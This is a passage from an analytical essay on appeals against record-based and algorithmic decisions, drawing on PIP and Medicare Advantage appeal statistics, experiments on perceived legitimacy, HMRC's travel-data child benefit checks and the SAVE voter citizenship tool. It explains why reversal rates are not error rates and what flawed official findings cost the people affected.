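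British officials tried something similar with Personal Independence Payment, which helps people with the extra costs of a disability. Claimants who disagree with a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider it. In 2019 the department began phoning some of them to collect more evidence at this stage. According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 per cent in January 2019 to 39 per cent in December. There was no comparison group, and the share has fallen to 28 per cent over the last five years, so the calls may not explain the whole rise. The rise is still reasonable evidence that many claimants had a better case than their papers showed.

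A reviewer might also accept the computer's output without properly checking it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded from the wider research that people mostly can't do the checking such policies expect. Green also argues that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. This research concerns people who check an algorithm's output when the decision is made. A tribunal hears the case months later, often with the claimant present and new evidence, and British tribunals frequently disagree with officials.

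### How often people appeal and win

The best recent statistics come from disability benefits in England and Wales and from private health insurance in the United States. Neither system mainly reuses official findings, and human assessors make many of the decisions, so the figures are evidence about appeals in general.

About 33 million people, mostly older Americans, have private Medicare Advantage plans instead of the government's traditional Medicare insurance. Their doctors often need the insurer's approval before a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 4.1 million requests that insurers refused in full or in part. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general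 (HHS OIG), looks more closely at short stays in skilled nursing facilities after hospital.

| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First PIP decisions after an assessment, 2021 to 2025 | 7% | 65% of those heard | 3% |
| Reviews of existing PIP awards after an assessment, 2021 to 2025 | 4% | 80% of those heard | 1% |
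| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | about 9% |
| Medicare Advantage refusals of nursing facility stays, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | about 17% |

The PIP rows cover all decisions, including those that gave people what they wanted, while the American rows cover only refusals. The PIP figures also leave out cases the department conceded after the person had appealed but before the tribunal heard the case. This happened in 19 per cent of appeals against first decisions and 45 per cent of appeals against reviews.

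In April to June 2026, the latest quarter with figures, claimants won 67 per cent of PIP hearings, against 45 per cent for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Across all social security cases, the tribunal took an average of 37 weeks to finish a case. About 129,000 cases were still open at the end of June, 63 per cent more than a year earlier, though the tribunal service thinks it may have overcounted by about 5,000.

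KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a success rate of 67 per cent for Medicare Advantage appeals in 2025. This figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it does not show a fall from the earlier 80.7 per cent. On the same basis, patients won 47 per cent of appeals in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43 per cent in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. The rules let insurers publish the percentage without the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports a success rate of zero may have had no appeals.

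### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

The appeal success rates in the table, 81 per cent for insurers' refusals and 65 per cent for DWP's decisions, can't be read as error rates for all such decisions, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. In the two PIP rows, for example, claimants won more often when they appealed against a review than against a first decision, yet a smaller share of reviews ended in a successful appeal. In 93 per cent of reviews the person kept an award, so relatively few people had reason to appeal, and those who did may have had unusually strong cases.

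Agencies with very different error rates can publish identical appeal statistics. Suppose two agencies each flag 10,000 people, but the first flags 2,000 of them wrongly and the second 5,000. At each agency, 800 wrongly flagged people appeal and 640 succeed, while 400 correctly flagged people appeal and 40 succeed. Both agencies therefore report 1,200 appeals and a reversal rate of 57 per cent. These figures exclude most of the wrongly flagged people at both agencies, because they never appealed.

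The Medicare Advantage figures are similarly inconclusive. Appeals reversed about 9 per cent of the refusals in 2024, and nobody appealed another 88.5 per cent. Even if the insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anything from 9 to 98 per cent. Both extremes are implausible, but only other evidence can narrow the range. People who don't appeal may have weaker cases, or they may be too ill to do so. After seeing that 95 per cent of appeals over nursing facility stays succeeded, the inspector general worried about the refusals that nobody had appealed.

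A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. KFF notes that a doctor may have left a necessary document out of the original request. Reversal rates also depend on who does the reviewing. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two American programmes. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. If so, the higher reversal rate partly reflects better reviewing, much as Shavell's argument about incentives would predict. The same insurers had far lower reversal rates for other types of care. ASHE, a professional society for health-care engineers, reports that insurers reversed 36 per cent of the refusals of long-term hospital care that patients appealed and 43 per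 cent for inpatient rehabilitation, where rates ranged from 14 to 86 per cent.

An audit of a random sample of people who never appealed would supply the missing number. In each invented agency, 8,800 people didn't appeal. An auditor who investigated 400 of them would expect to find about 55 wrongly flagged people at the first agency and about 191 at the second. The estimated error rates would usually be off by no more than three to five percentage points, too little to confuse the two agencies. The auditor would also need to sample people who appealed and lost, because tribunals make mistakes too. For Hallett's agency, the auditor would have to check court attendance sheets and evidence of where people live. An agency can also re-examine every case, as the UK tax authority did after its child benefit check went wrong.

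The same inspector general came close to such an audit in a 2022 report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care*. Experts reviewed a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and found that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Patients and doctors appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals in 2019 and won more than eight in ten of those appeals. The reversal rate on appeal was about six times the error rate in the sample. But successful appeals amounted to only about 6 per cent of refusals, so they probably corrected no more than half of the mistakes. This estimate is rough, because the sample covers one week while the appeal figures cover a year, and some reversals may have depended on new documents.

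### What it takes to contest a refusal

In Shavell's model, the cost of appealing is a single number, *c*. *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026), a KFF Health News investigation, describes what made up that cost for Marie Noon, who has a rare form of inflammatory arthritis and takes eight medicines a day. She had gone back to work, and she applied for Medicaid in August 2025 after losing her private insurance. She was eligible for Freedom to Work, Michigan's Medicaid programme for disabled people with jobs.

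In September Michigan refused Noon's application. Its notice gave incorrect information about her income and stated that she wasn't disabled. Her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, believes that the state already had the information it needed to show that Noon was disabled, but that its computer system failed to register it and so applied the wrong income test. When Noon phoned for help, the state's staff didn't know about the programme she had applied to.

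She got her coverage in January after contesting the decision for months, and a statistician would count her case as a successful appeal. Before then she paid hundreds of dollars for medicines, hunted for discount coupons and agreed with her doctor to have fewer appointments. The refusal made the appeal harder, because she had to manage a serious illness without insurance while she appealed. She often wanted to give up, although she was good with computers and had a specialist lawyer.

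One case can't show how many people in Noon's position gave up. Kolosova's organisation, which represents disabled people, gets perhaps two or three calls a month about refusals under Freedom to Work, but those come only from people who thought of calling a lawyer. The consulting firm Deloitte, which runs the computer system, says it found no faults that routinely cause refusals for disabled people, and Michigan says it isn't aware of any systemic problem. Neither would answer detailed questions about Noon. Kolosova hasn't been able to meet state officials to find out what went wrong, so even after winning she can't tell whether the next applicant will have the same trouble.

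In 2024, mental health organisations warned that Michigan's system was moving disabled people from full Medicaid into Plan First, which covers only family planning and sexual health. Since January 2025, the system has had to consider every other kind of coverage before it can approve someone for Plan First. The state says it did not make the change to correct system errors, and KFF Health News does not report how many people the change has helped. But a check before approval can protect people who would never have known they had anything to appeal.

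## Experiments and surveys on when people accept a decision

Some of the Medicare Advantage patients who didn't appeal may have accepted the refusal because they thought the insurer had treated them fairly. Psychologists and political scientists have spent decades studying when people accept decisions that go against them, and their studies measure perceived legitimacy.

### Fair treatment and favourable results

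The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people care about how an authority treats them as well as whether they win. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by phone, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to see these institutions as legitimate, and those who saw them as legitimate were more likely to say that they obeyed the law. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler divides fair procedure into fair decision-making, which requires voice and neutrality, and fair personal treatment, which requires trust and respect. A polite, even-handed official who lets Hallett explain himself could meet all these requirements without being able to do anything about Hallett's warrant.

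*How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* sets out one explanation for Tyler's findings, which is that people use the fairness of a court's procedures to estimate how likely it is to have found the truth. This is a sensible way to judge a trial, since a judge who listens to both sides probably makes fewer mistakes than one who doesn't. It works badly for a borrowed finding, because a careful hearing at the benefits agency gives Hallett almost no information about whether the court clerk marked the attendance sheet correctly.

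Cause and effect are hard to separate in surveys like Tyler's, since people may call a procedure fair because they won. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) combined the procedure, the outcome, perceived fairness and acceptance in a single causal model. They tested it with field experiments and with vignette experiments, in which people react to a short description of a situation. The results supported central parts of the theory of procedural fairness, but whether people accepted a decision depended by far the most on whether they got the outcome they wanted. They concluded that democratic governments can do little to win acceptance of policy decisions by improving their procedures.

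These results can be reconciled. Suppose that acceptance rises by half a point for every point of perceived fairness, on scales of 0 to 100. A survey would find a strong link between the two. But a new kind of hearing that raises perceived fairness by 10 points would raise acceptance by only 5, whereas winning might raise it by 40. An agency controls the hearing but only partly controls how fair it seems.

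Tyler mostly studied the police and courts, where an official deals with one person at a time, while Esaiasson and colleagues' conclusion is about policies. An official at a benefits office has more opportunity to show Hallett respect than a parliament does with each citizen. Hallett's rent is also at stake, which probably makes the outcome matter more to him. De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022) point out in *It's Not Over When It's Over?* that political scientists have tended to study what happens before a decision. Appeals come afterwards, and some of the research on algorithms has tested them directly.

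### How much an overseer or an appeal makes up for

Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), asked 294 Americans on Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk, to each rate 30 short descriptions of government decisions made by computer. The decisions concerned potholes, school funding, police patrols, health services and parole. The researchers randomly varied the decision, the source of the data, the share of decisions that had turned out to be wrong (10 to 50 per cent) and the governance. The organisation might do nothing, notify citizens that a computer program made the decision, or hire a professional to oversee it. Participants used a slider, scored from −100 to 100, to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate."

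| Change in the description | Average effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| A human overseer instead of notice | +11.1 |
| Neither notice nor an overseer, instead of notice | −23.0 |
| Data from people's online browsing, instead of data gathered for this decision | −8.3 |
| Ten percentage points more mistakes | −10.8 |

Replacing notice with an overseer therefore more than made up for using browsing data. Going from no governance to an overseer added about 34 points, slightly more than the 32 points lost when the error rate rose from 10 to 40 per cent. If these effects simply add up, an agency with an overseer and a 40 per cent error rate could seem just as legitimate as an agency with no governance and a 10 per cent error rate.

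The overseer helped most when the stakes were high. Compared with notice, it added 19 points for parole and 17 for policing, but had no clear effect for potholes. But mistakes reduced legitimacy about as much when the city repaired the wrong potholes as when patients wrongly went without care. Participants also judged people more harshly than computers. Another 305 participants, who rated the same decisions made by human officials, took off 14.8 points for every ten percentage points of mistakes.

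Participants may have assumed that the overseer would catch the mistakes they had just read about, although the description didn't promise this. If so, they credited the agency with corrections that might never happen. Green's review of human oversight suggests that people often can't do this kind of checking. Waldman and Martin warn that their results don't show that a human overseer is the best form of governance, since they compared it only with notice and with no governance measure.

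Martin and Waldman (2022) also studied companies' decisions in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, using nine surveys of 384 to 538 people each. The surveys described computer programs that chose advertisements or songs, removed videos, hired staff or settled insurance claims. Decisions with a bad outcome for the person, such as an unpaid claim, got an average rating of −4, compared with 33 for decisions with a good outcome. When the person could appeal to a review board, the rating for bad outcomes rose to 18, which closed about three-fifths of the gap.

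That comparison probably overstates the effect of appeals, because the ratings with and without an appeal come from different surveys. Within the survey that varied both outcome and governance, ratings were only 8 points higher with an appeal than with notice, and no higher with a human overseer than with notice. Respondents also couldn't tell from the descriptions whether the insurer owed the money, so a bad outcome may not have been a mistake. The experiment therefore tested whether an appeal makes losing more acceptable, not whether it makes up for an injustice.

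Appeals helped much less when participants read that the program had partly relied on the person's race. The average rating was −34 without an appeal and −32 with one, which is no clear difference. Ratings were higher when the program had relied on the day of the week, and an appeal raised them from −22 to −13. A good outcome didn't make up for the use of race either, so participants judged these decisions rather like the philosophers who insist on sound grounds.

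The day of the week is an extreme error of fit, since it has nothing to do with whether someone can do a job. A warrant seems much more relevant to whether Hallett is fleeing, so people may object to it less, even though it doesn't answer that question. To object at all, they would also have to know that the agency was relying on it. Martin and Waldman told participants what the program had used, but Michigan's letters to Walter Barry didn't mention a warrant.

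### Explanations, appeals and human checks

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tried to separate the effects of several safeguards. Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Half the versions explained how much each fact had counted and what would have changed the result. In half the versions, a bank employee checked the decision if the computer's confidence was low. Depending on the version, Kim had no way to contest the refusal, could object and supply new information, or could ask for a different person to decide again.

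Explanations raised *informational fairness*, or how adequate people think the information is, and accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in those ratings that the other safeguards didn't explain. The chance to contest the refusal raised *procedural fairness*, or how fair people think the process is, and accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in those ratings, measured the same way. Procedural fairness predicted how fair people thought the decision was overall more strongly than informational fairness did. The employee's check had no detectable effect. The results were about seven times as likely if the check made no difference to procedural fairness as if it did, which is moderate evidence that it made none.

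Even with an appeal, participants didn't think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for Kim's voice in the process was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to add information and −0.65 with a new human reviewer. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed below zero. An appeal may therefore make a process seem fairer while people still doubt that the person can change anything.

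Yurrita and colleagues expected explanations to alter the effect of an appeal, but found no evidence that they did. This does not necessarily contradict Huang and Grote, who think people need information to contest a decision, because participants only had to rate the appeal Kim was offered, not write one. Someone may find an appeal reassuring and discover only when they try to use it that the bank's letter gives them nothing to dispute. The researchers chose an invented customer partly because people tend to judge fairness by whether they themselves won, so real customers in Kim's position would probably have judged the decision more harshly.

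*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) found that human involvement did affect how fair people thought a decision was. The study used vignettes about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement, with four levels of human involvement. Participants rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement as fairest and fully automated decisions as least fair. Their beliefs about which procedures were more accurate explained part of the difference, which fits the idea that people use the procedure to judge whether the answer is right.

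*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, includes the 2023 loan experiment and follows it with interviews and a large quantitative study of human intervention in a public-sector setting. This time, human intervention made decisions seem fairer. How much it helped depended on who the decision-maker was, what kind of model the system used and where the data came from. The two results don't directly conflict, because the bank employee in the loan experiment looked only at cases where the computer was unsure.

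That difference matters for reused findings. A program that compares a list of warrants with a list of benefit recipients can flag a doubtful match between two names, but it cannot flag doubt about whether a warrant is sound. If officials review only the cases the program flags, they will never review Hallett's. The dissertation argues that human intervention should mean more than having a person make the final decision, and its result on the source of the data suggests that people may care whether anyone has checked the official finding. Its interviews showed that people rely on officials and third parties when they contest a decision, as Walter Barry relied on his mother and a police officer with a fingerprint kit.

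### Canadian visas, in official documents and on Reddit

Participants in experiments react to a safeguard that a researcher has described clearly, but real applicants may not know that a safeguard exists. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the official account of a Canadian visa system with what applicants wrote online about their cases.

The system sorts applications for temporary visas by complexity. It can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. The immigration department completed an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a standard government questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them. The department reported that the system was easy to explain and had "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms. Reviewers at Canada's National Research Council praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency.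 The assessment also mentions bias tests and audit trails, but much of that material isn't public.

Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration in September 2025. They used software to group the posts by subject, then read the three groups about temporary visas, which made up about 5 per cent of the posts. One poster's friend had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having C$1,500 for the stay. The refusal letter listed insufficient finances as a reason, and the poster asked how much would have been enough. Others asked whether a US visa would speed things up, or compared waiting times because they didn't trust the official estimate. One pregnant woman was trying to get her parents to Canada before her due date.

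Das and colleagues mainly contrast officials and auditors, who can follow how the system works, with applicants, who have to piece it together from each other's stories. They call this an *epistemic asymmetry*. They also found that the official documents paid little attention to differences between nationalities or to the harm caused by waiting. Even a decision tree that is perfectly transparent to a reviewer in Ottawa can be useless to an applicant who can't find out which of their bank statements an officer doubted.

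The posters rarely argued that a refusal was illegitimate. They mostly asked how to do better next time, which is recourse rather than contestation. The small number of objections doesn't necessarily mean that applicants accepted the decisions, because a person who needs another visa has good reason to be polite. We can't tell from the study how many applicants held back for this reason, because Reddit users aren't a representative sample and nobody asked them whether they accepted the result. It is also unclear how much the sorting system affected any particular poster, since officers made all the refusals.

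### When the finding is doubtful

None of these studies told participants that the official finding behind a decision was doubtful. Waldman and Martin came closest, because they gave error rates, but their participants couldn't tell whether the mistakes came from bad records, a poor model or an unsuitable rule. Their comparison of data sources also leaves out warrants, which are neither browsing data nor data gathered for the benefits decision. People may trust a warrant because a judge signed it, or distrust it once they learn that the judge never heard from Hallett.

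An experiment could fairly easily test whether people distinguish appeals that can correct an unsound warrant from appeals that can't. All participants would read that an agency had stopped Hallett's payment because of a warrant. One group would learn nothing about the warrant's quality, another that 5 per cent of the court's warrants are unsound, and a third that 40 per cent are. Within each group, some would read that he had no appeal, some that a tribunal could check only his identity, and some that it could also ask the court to re-examine the warrant. If the identity-only appeal raised acceptance as much when 40 per cent of warrants were unsound as when 5 per cent were, people would be crediting it with a correction it can't make. If only the appeal that included the warrant raised acceptance, people would be better at judging remedies than existing experiments can show.

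Even a very clear result would show only what people accept, and Stone and Mittelstadt treat acceptance as a poor guide to who has the right to decide. Hallett would still be entitled to his payment if every participant moved the slider to 100. Acceptance has some practical value, since people are less likely to answer letters from an agency that nobody trusts. But when an agency earns trust with a procedure that leaves mistakes in place, it may also discourage the people who could have exposed them.

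In the earlier example of 2,000 people whose payments an agency wrongly stopped, 40 per cent appealed and 80 per cent of those won, which left 1,360 mistakes. Suppose the agency rewrites its letters more warmly and promises that a trained officer oversees every case. If the officer corrects nothing and the reassurance cuts the share who appeal to 30 per cent, 1,520 mistakes remain. An agency that tracked only satisfaction and complaints would record this as an improvement, although 160 more people had lost money they were owed. The letters might instead encourage people to appeal by convincing them that somebody would listen, and none of these experiments measured which effect is larger.

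## Investigations of four systems in use

Auditors, reporters and public inquiries have examined four systems that used official records to stop payments, demand money back or take voters off the rolls. Investigators with access to an agency's files can count the people it treated wrongly, which experiments on acceptance can't do. The files also show what officials knew and how long the mistakes lasted.

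### Airline records and child benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who normally have to live in the UK. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns sixteen, so payments can continue for years after a family moves abroad. The National Audit Office, in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), describes how HMRC tried to find these families.

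HMRC gives a list of claimants to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which returns the names of those who seem to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office works this out mainly from details that airlines collect before a flight, so a claimant who cancels a trip can still appear to have left. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could not establish where somebody lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

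In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the names of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and got 4,262 matches. It dropped 79 of them for reasons such as an enquiry already under way. Experienced staff looked up the rest in PAYE, the payroll tax system, and dropped another 527 people who seemed to have a continuing job in the UK. HMRC stopped the payments of the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other child benefit checks, and took this as support for stopping payments first. But even with the payroll check in place, 1,411 eligible families temporarily lost their payments.

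The full programme began in August 2025. The experienced staff weren't available in time, and HMRC thought the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. A workshop of operations and policy staff therefore moved the check to the end of the process, after the payment had stopped. The workshop also decided that travel to most European countries would trigger a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC hadn't planned and didn't notice until the rollout was under way.

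By October HMRC had stopped 23,794 payments. It told the auditors that staff, not a computer, had made each decision. Without the payroll check, though, those staff had little besides the match to tell them whether a family still lived in the UK. The outcomes by April 2026 were as follows:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
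| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%), before any payment stopped | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, HMRC stopped payments to 14,156 families whom it later cleared, or 59 per cent of the total. The National Audit Office's own summary gives the figure only as "over 8000", apparently because it leaves out the people HMRC cleared using payroll records.

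The missing payroll check can't directly explain the fall from 54 to 38 per cent, because the percentages count people cleared by payroll records at both stages. The auditors warn that the stages are hard to compare. HMRC attributes the difference to its decision, once problems emerged, to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. If so, some people who had moved abroad may have kept their benefit in 2025, or some people who lived in the UK may have failed to produce the right documents in 2024. HMRC also ended payments to people who never replied, so the "ineligible" rows may include eligible families. The auditors did not examine individual claims and can't say how many.

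Many of the mistakes were errors of fit. The outward flights were real and the records belonged to the right people, but the families hadn't moved abroad. About 800 of the claimants in the rollout lived in Northern Ireland, where someone can fly out of Belfast, come back through Dublin and drive home across the border. Other families had returned by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel. HMRC also stopped payments for some children born after the supposed absence. Some mistakes were errors in the match, where the travel records belonged to somebody else.

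HMRC corrected many of these mistakes without waiting for appeals. Calls from claimants rose in October, and reporters and members of parliament took up the cases. Within two to four weeks after the problems emerged, HMRC stopped opening enquiries, ran a simpler payroll check on everyone whose payment it had suspended, and restored 5,327 payments automatically. It had settled 76 per cent of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93 per cent by the end of December, but it couldn't tell the auditors how long families typically went without money. By April it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee notes on its inquiry page, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), that another committee had called HMRC's approach cavalier.

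Keeping the payroll check at the start might have spared 5,327 families, but the other 8,829 would still have lost their payments. A month's notice would have protected everyone who could answer in time, at little cost. At 2026 rates, a month's benefit is about £117 for one child and £195 for two. Paying the 9,010 ineligible claimants for an extra month would have cost roughly £1.1 million if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million.

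That estimate comes to more than £6,000 for each ineligible claim, so it must include several years of payments. It is less than half of the £128 million that HMRC expected in the first year, partly because HMRC completed fewer enquiries than planned. HMRC still expects to save £366 million over five years and about £14 for every £1 it spends, but it based those figures on the pilot and has yet to revise them.

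Since March 2026, families have had a month to answer before their payments stop, and a second month before HMRC ends the claim. HMRC checks payroll records first, and the Home Office now includes sea and rail crossings in the travel record. HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, asks for fewer documents and has shortened the first letter. It opened 50 new enquiries a week at first and later 100. HMRC again treats the travel record mostly as a reason to inquire, as the Home Office had advised, although a family that never replies still loses its benefit.

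### Citizenship checks on American voters

The US government built the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system, or SAVE, about 40 years ago to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Officials looked people up one at a time by immigration number. In 2025, on President Trump's orders, the Department of Homeland Security connected SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload whole voter rolls. A senior official boasted to an activist group that his team had tested and released the new version in two weeks, according to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune.

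SAVE first looks up a voter's citizenship in the Social Security records. If the entry shows a noncitizen, the department searches other databases for a more recent record. Immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the entry may never change. The department has better information in its own immigration files, but searching those requires an identifier that SAVE can't always find. Passport records also help, but the department added them only after Missouri's first search. Most of the known mistakes are therefore errors in the finding, where a once-correct status is out of date. Another common cause is that children can become citizens automatically through a parent without anybody updating their records (Washington Times, 2026).

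The government told the Supreme Court in September 2026 that SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,300, as potential noncitizens (NPR, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*, 2026).

A study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gives the best estimate of how many flagged people are citizens. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, reports that the study covered four jurisdictions with detailed data and found that SAVE was wrong about at least one in five of the people it flagged. Stella (2026), in *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*, gives the figure as 22 per cent and quotes the think tank's view that the true figure is "likely higher". Stella writes for Democracy Docket, whose founder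 represents Democratic politicians in the litigation over SAVE, but both reports give the same main result.

Missouri at first searched for only about 6,000 voters whom officials already had some reason to doubt. In November 2025 the state sent counties its lists of flagged voters and told them to bar those voters temporarily while it checked the results. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, found that her list included a man her own staff had registered at his naturalisation ceremony. About 70 clerks from both parties complained to the speaker of the state's House of Representatives. In January the state sent out shorter lists and told counties to restore everyone it had removed from the lists. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said "good point" when reporters asked whether it was a problem to bar people before checking.

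Texas searched its roll of more than 18 million voters and flagged 2,724. It sent the names to the counties, which were to investigate, ask for proof of citizenship and remove anyone who didn't reply. The secretary of state's office said it hadn't checked the names first because it isn't an investigative agency. But the state's driving licence agency requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote there and keeps copies. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that hundreds of the flagged voters had registered that way.

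The lists changed a great deal wherever somebody looked at another record:

| County | Flagged at first | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 133 still on the list in January 2026 |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 33 still on the list in January 2026 |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 proved citizenship, 14 had said on their forms that they weren't citizens |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 were citizens |
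| Potter, Texas | 9 | 3 had proof on file with the state |
| Duval, Texas | 3 | All 3 were citizens |

Reports differ on how many of the 97 flagged voters in Travis County, which includes Austin, had already proved their citizenship to the licensing agency. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found 11, while The Washington Times, citing the county, gives 65.

The two newsrooms also collected results from 97 Texas counties that had tried to verify their lists, and found that just over 5 per cent of the people flagged were citizens. In May 2026 the state asked the licensing agency to check all 2,724 names, and the agency finished in June, according to The Texas Tribune. Stella puts the share of flagged Texans who turned out to be citizens at more than a fifth. The 5 per cent figure was low mainly because so few people had looked for evidence of citizenship.

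### The case for SAVE

Some of the flags were right. The 14 people in Denton County had stated on their registration forms that they weren't citizens, and election staff had registered them anyway. Others told clerks they had misunderstood a question when getting a driving licence. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reported that Louisiana had found 79 likely noncitizens who had voted at some point since the 1980s, Tennessee had referred 42 possible cases to the FBI, and Indiana had found at least 21. These numbers are small, but states have good reason to identify noncitizens on their rolls to keep the rolls accurate.

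Brian Broderick, who leads the federal division responsible for SAVE, admits that the system can't always find the latest information about people born abroad. He argues that his division supplies a tool and that the states decide what to do with the results. This is a fair account of how the work is divided, but it means that the issuing body can hold the states responsible, Texas can reply that it isn't an investigator, and the voter has to produce the papers. The consequences extend beyond the voter roll, because the department also refers flagged names to its own criminal investigators. It had referred more than 20,000 by March 2026.

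Supporters also cite a 98 per cent accuracy rate. According to the Washington Times, this is how often staff were right when they checked records by hand in 2025. The rate had been 99 per cent the year before, and the department has lowered its target to 97. As with Hallett's warrant check, even an accuracy rate for the whole system would reveal little about how often its flags are correct, since nearly everyone on a voter roll is a citizen.

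The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE "performs poorly" as the only test of citizenship but is valuable as a first screen. It can quickly confirm that nearly everyone on a voter roll is a citizen, leaving officials a short list to investigate. Both uses rely on data of the same quality and differ only in whether a SAVE result decides a voter's citizenship or prompts an investigation. In an earlier report (2025), the center had warned that hardly anyone was considering what protections flagged voters should have, and urged states to let those voters affirm their citizenship before removing them from the rolls.

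### What silence after a letter shows

Texas counties had to decide what to do about people who didn't answer. In Denton County, 26 of the 84 cases had clear answers. SAVE's error rate among the people it flagged there was between about 14 per cent, if the other 58 were all noncitizens, and about 83 per cent, if they were all citizens. Frank Phillips, the county's elections administrator, followed the state's instructions and removed everyone who missed the deadline, but he suspected that most of the people on the list were citizens.

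Anthony Nel was born in South Africa and became a US citizen as a teenager, when his parents naturalised. Joffe-Block (2026), in *Federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*, reports that Texas removed him from the voter rolls because he didn't respond in time to a letter asking for proof of citizenship. He later renewed his passport, showed it to the county and voted in the spring primary.

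People may not answer an official letter because they have moved, thrown it away as a scam, or lost a certificate that takes months to replace. Silence is still some evidence that a person is a noncitizen, because a noncitizen has no proof of citizenship to send. Suppose that 40 of 100 flagged people are citizens, that half of the citizens reply with proof, and that none of the noncitizens reply. Of the 80 people who stay silent, 20 are citizens. Silence raises the probability that a flagged person is a noncitizen from 60 to 75 per cent, but a county that removes everyone who is silent will remove 20 eligible voters. If only a quarter of the citizens reply, it will remove 30.

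A county that treats a failure to respond as proof of noncitizenship also makes its own statistics look better. It records Nel as a noncitizen until he shows a passport, and if he never does, SAVE's flag is counted as correct. HMRC's count of ineligible families has the same weakness.

### SAVE in court

In June 2026 Sparkle Sooknanan, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Congress had not authorized the government to combine the databases and that the government had broken privacy and administrative law. She blocked the new version of SAVE. An appeals court refused by two votes to one to suspend her order (Martinez, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS’s Overhauled Voter Database*). Meanwhile, a judge in Florida had ordered the government to restore the new features for four states that wanted them.

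The Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's order on 25 September. Federal law forbids states to remove voters "systematically" in the 90 days before a federal election but allows individual inquiries during that time. The majority reasoned that her order stopped the government from using SAVE for those inquiries and so made it harder to help states run the midterm elections. Justice Jackson, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, objected that the majority had not considered the harm SAVE might do if states cancelled the registrations of recently naturalised citizens or made them prove their citizenship before voting.

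The majority's argument works best where an official actually investigates each person. Lennon did investigate when she looked up the registration form, but Missouri had told counties to bar flagged voters before it tried to confirm SAVE's results.

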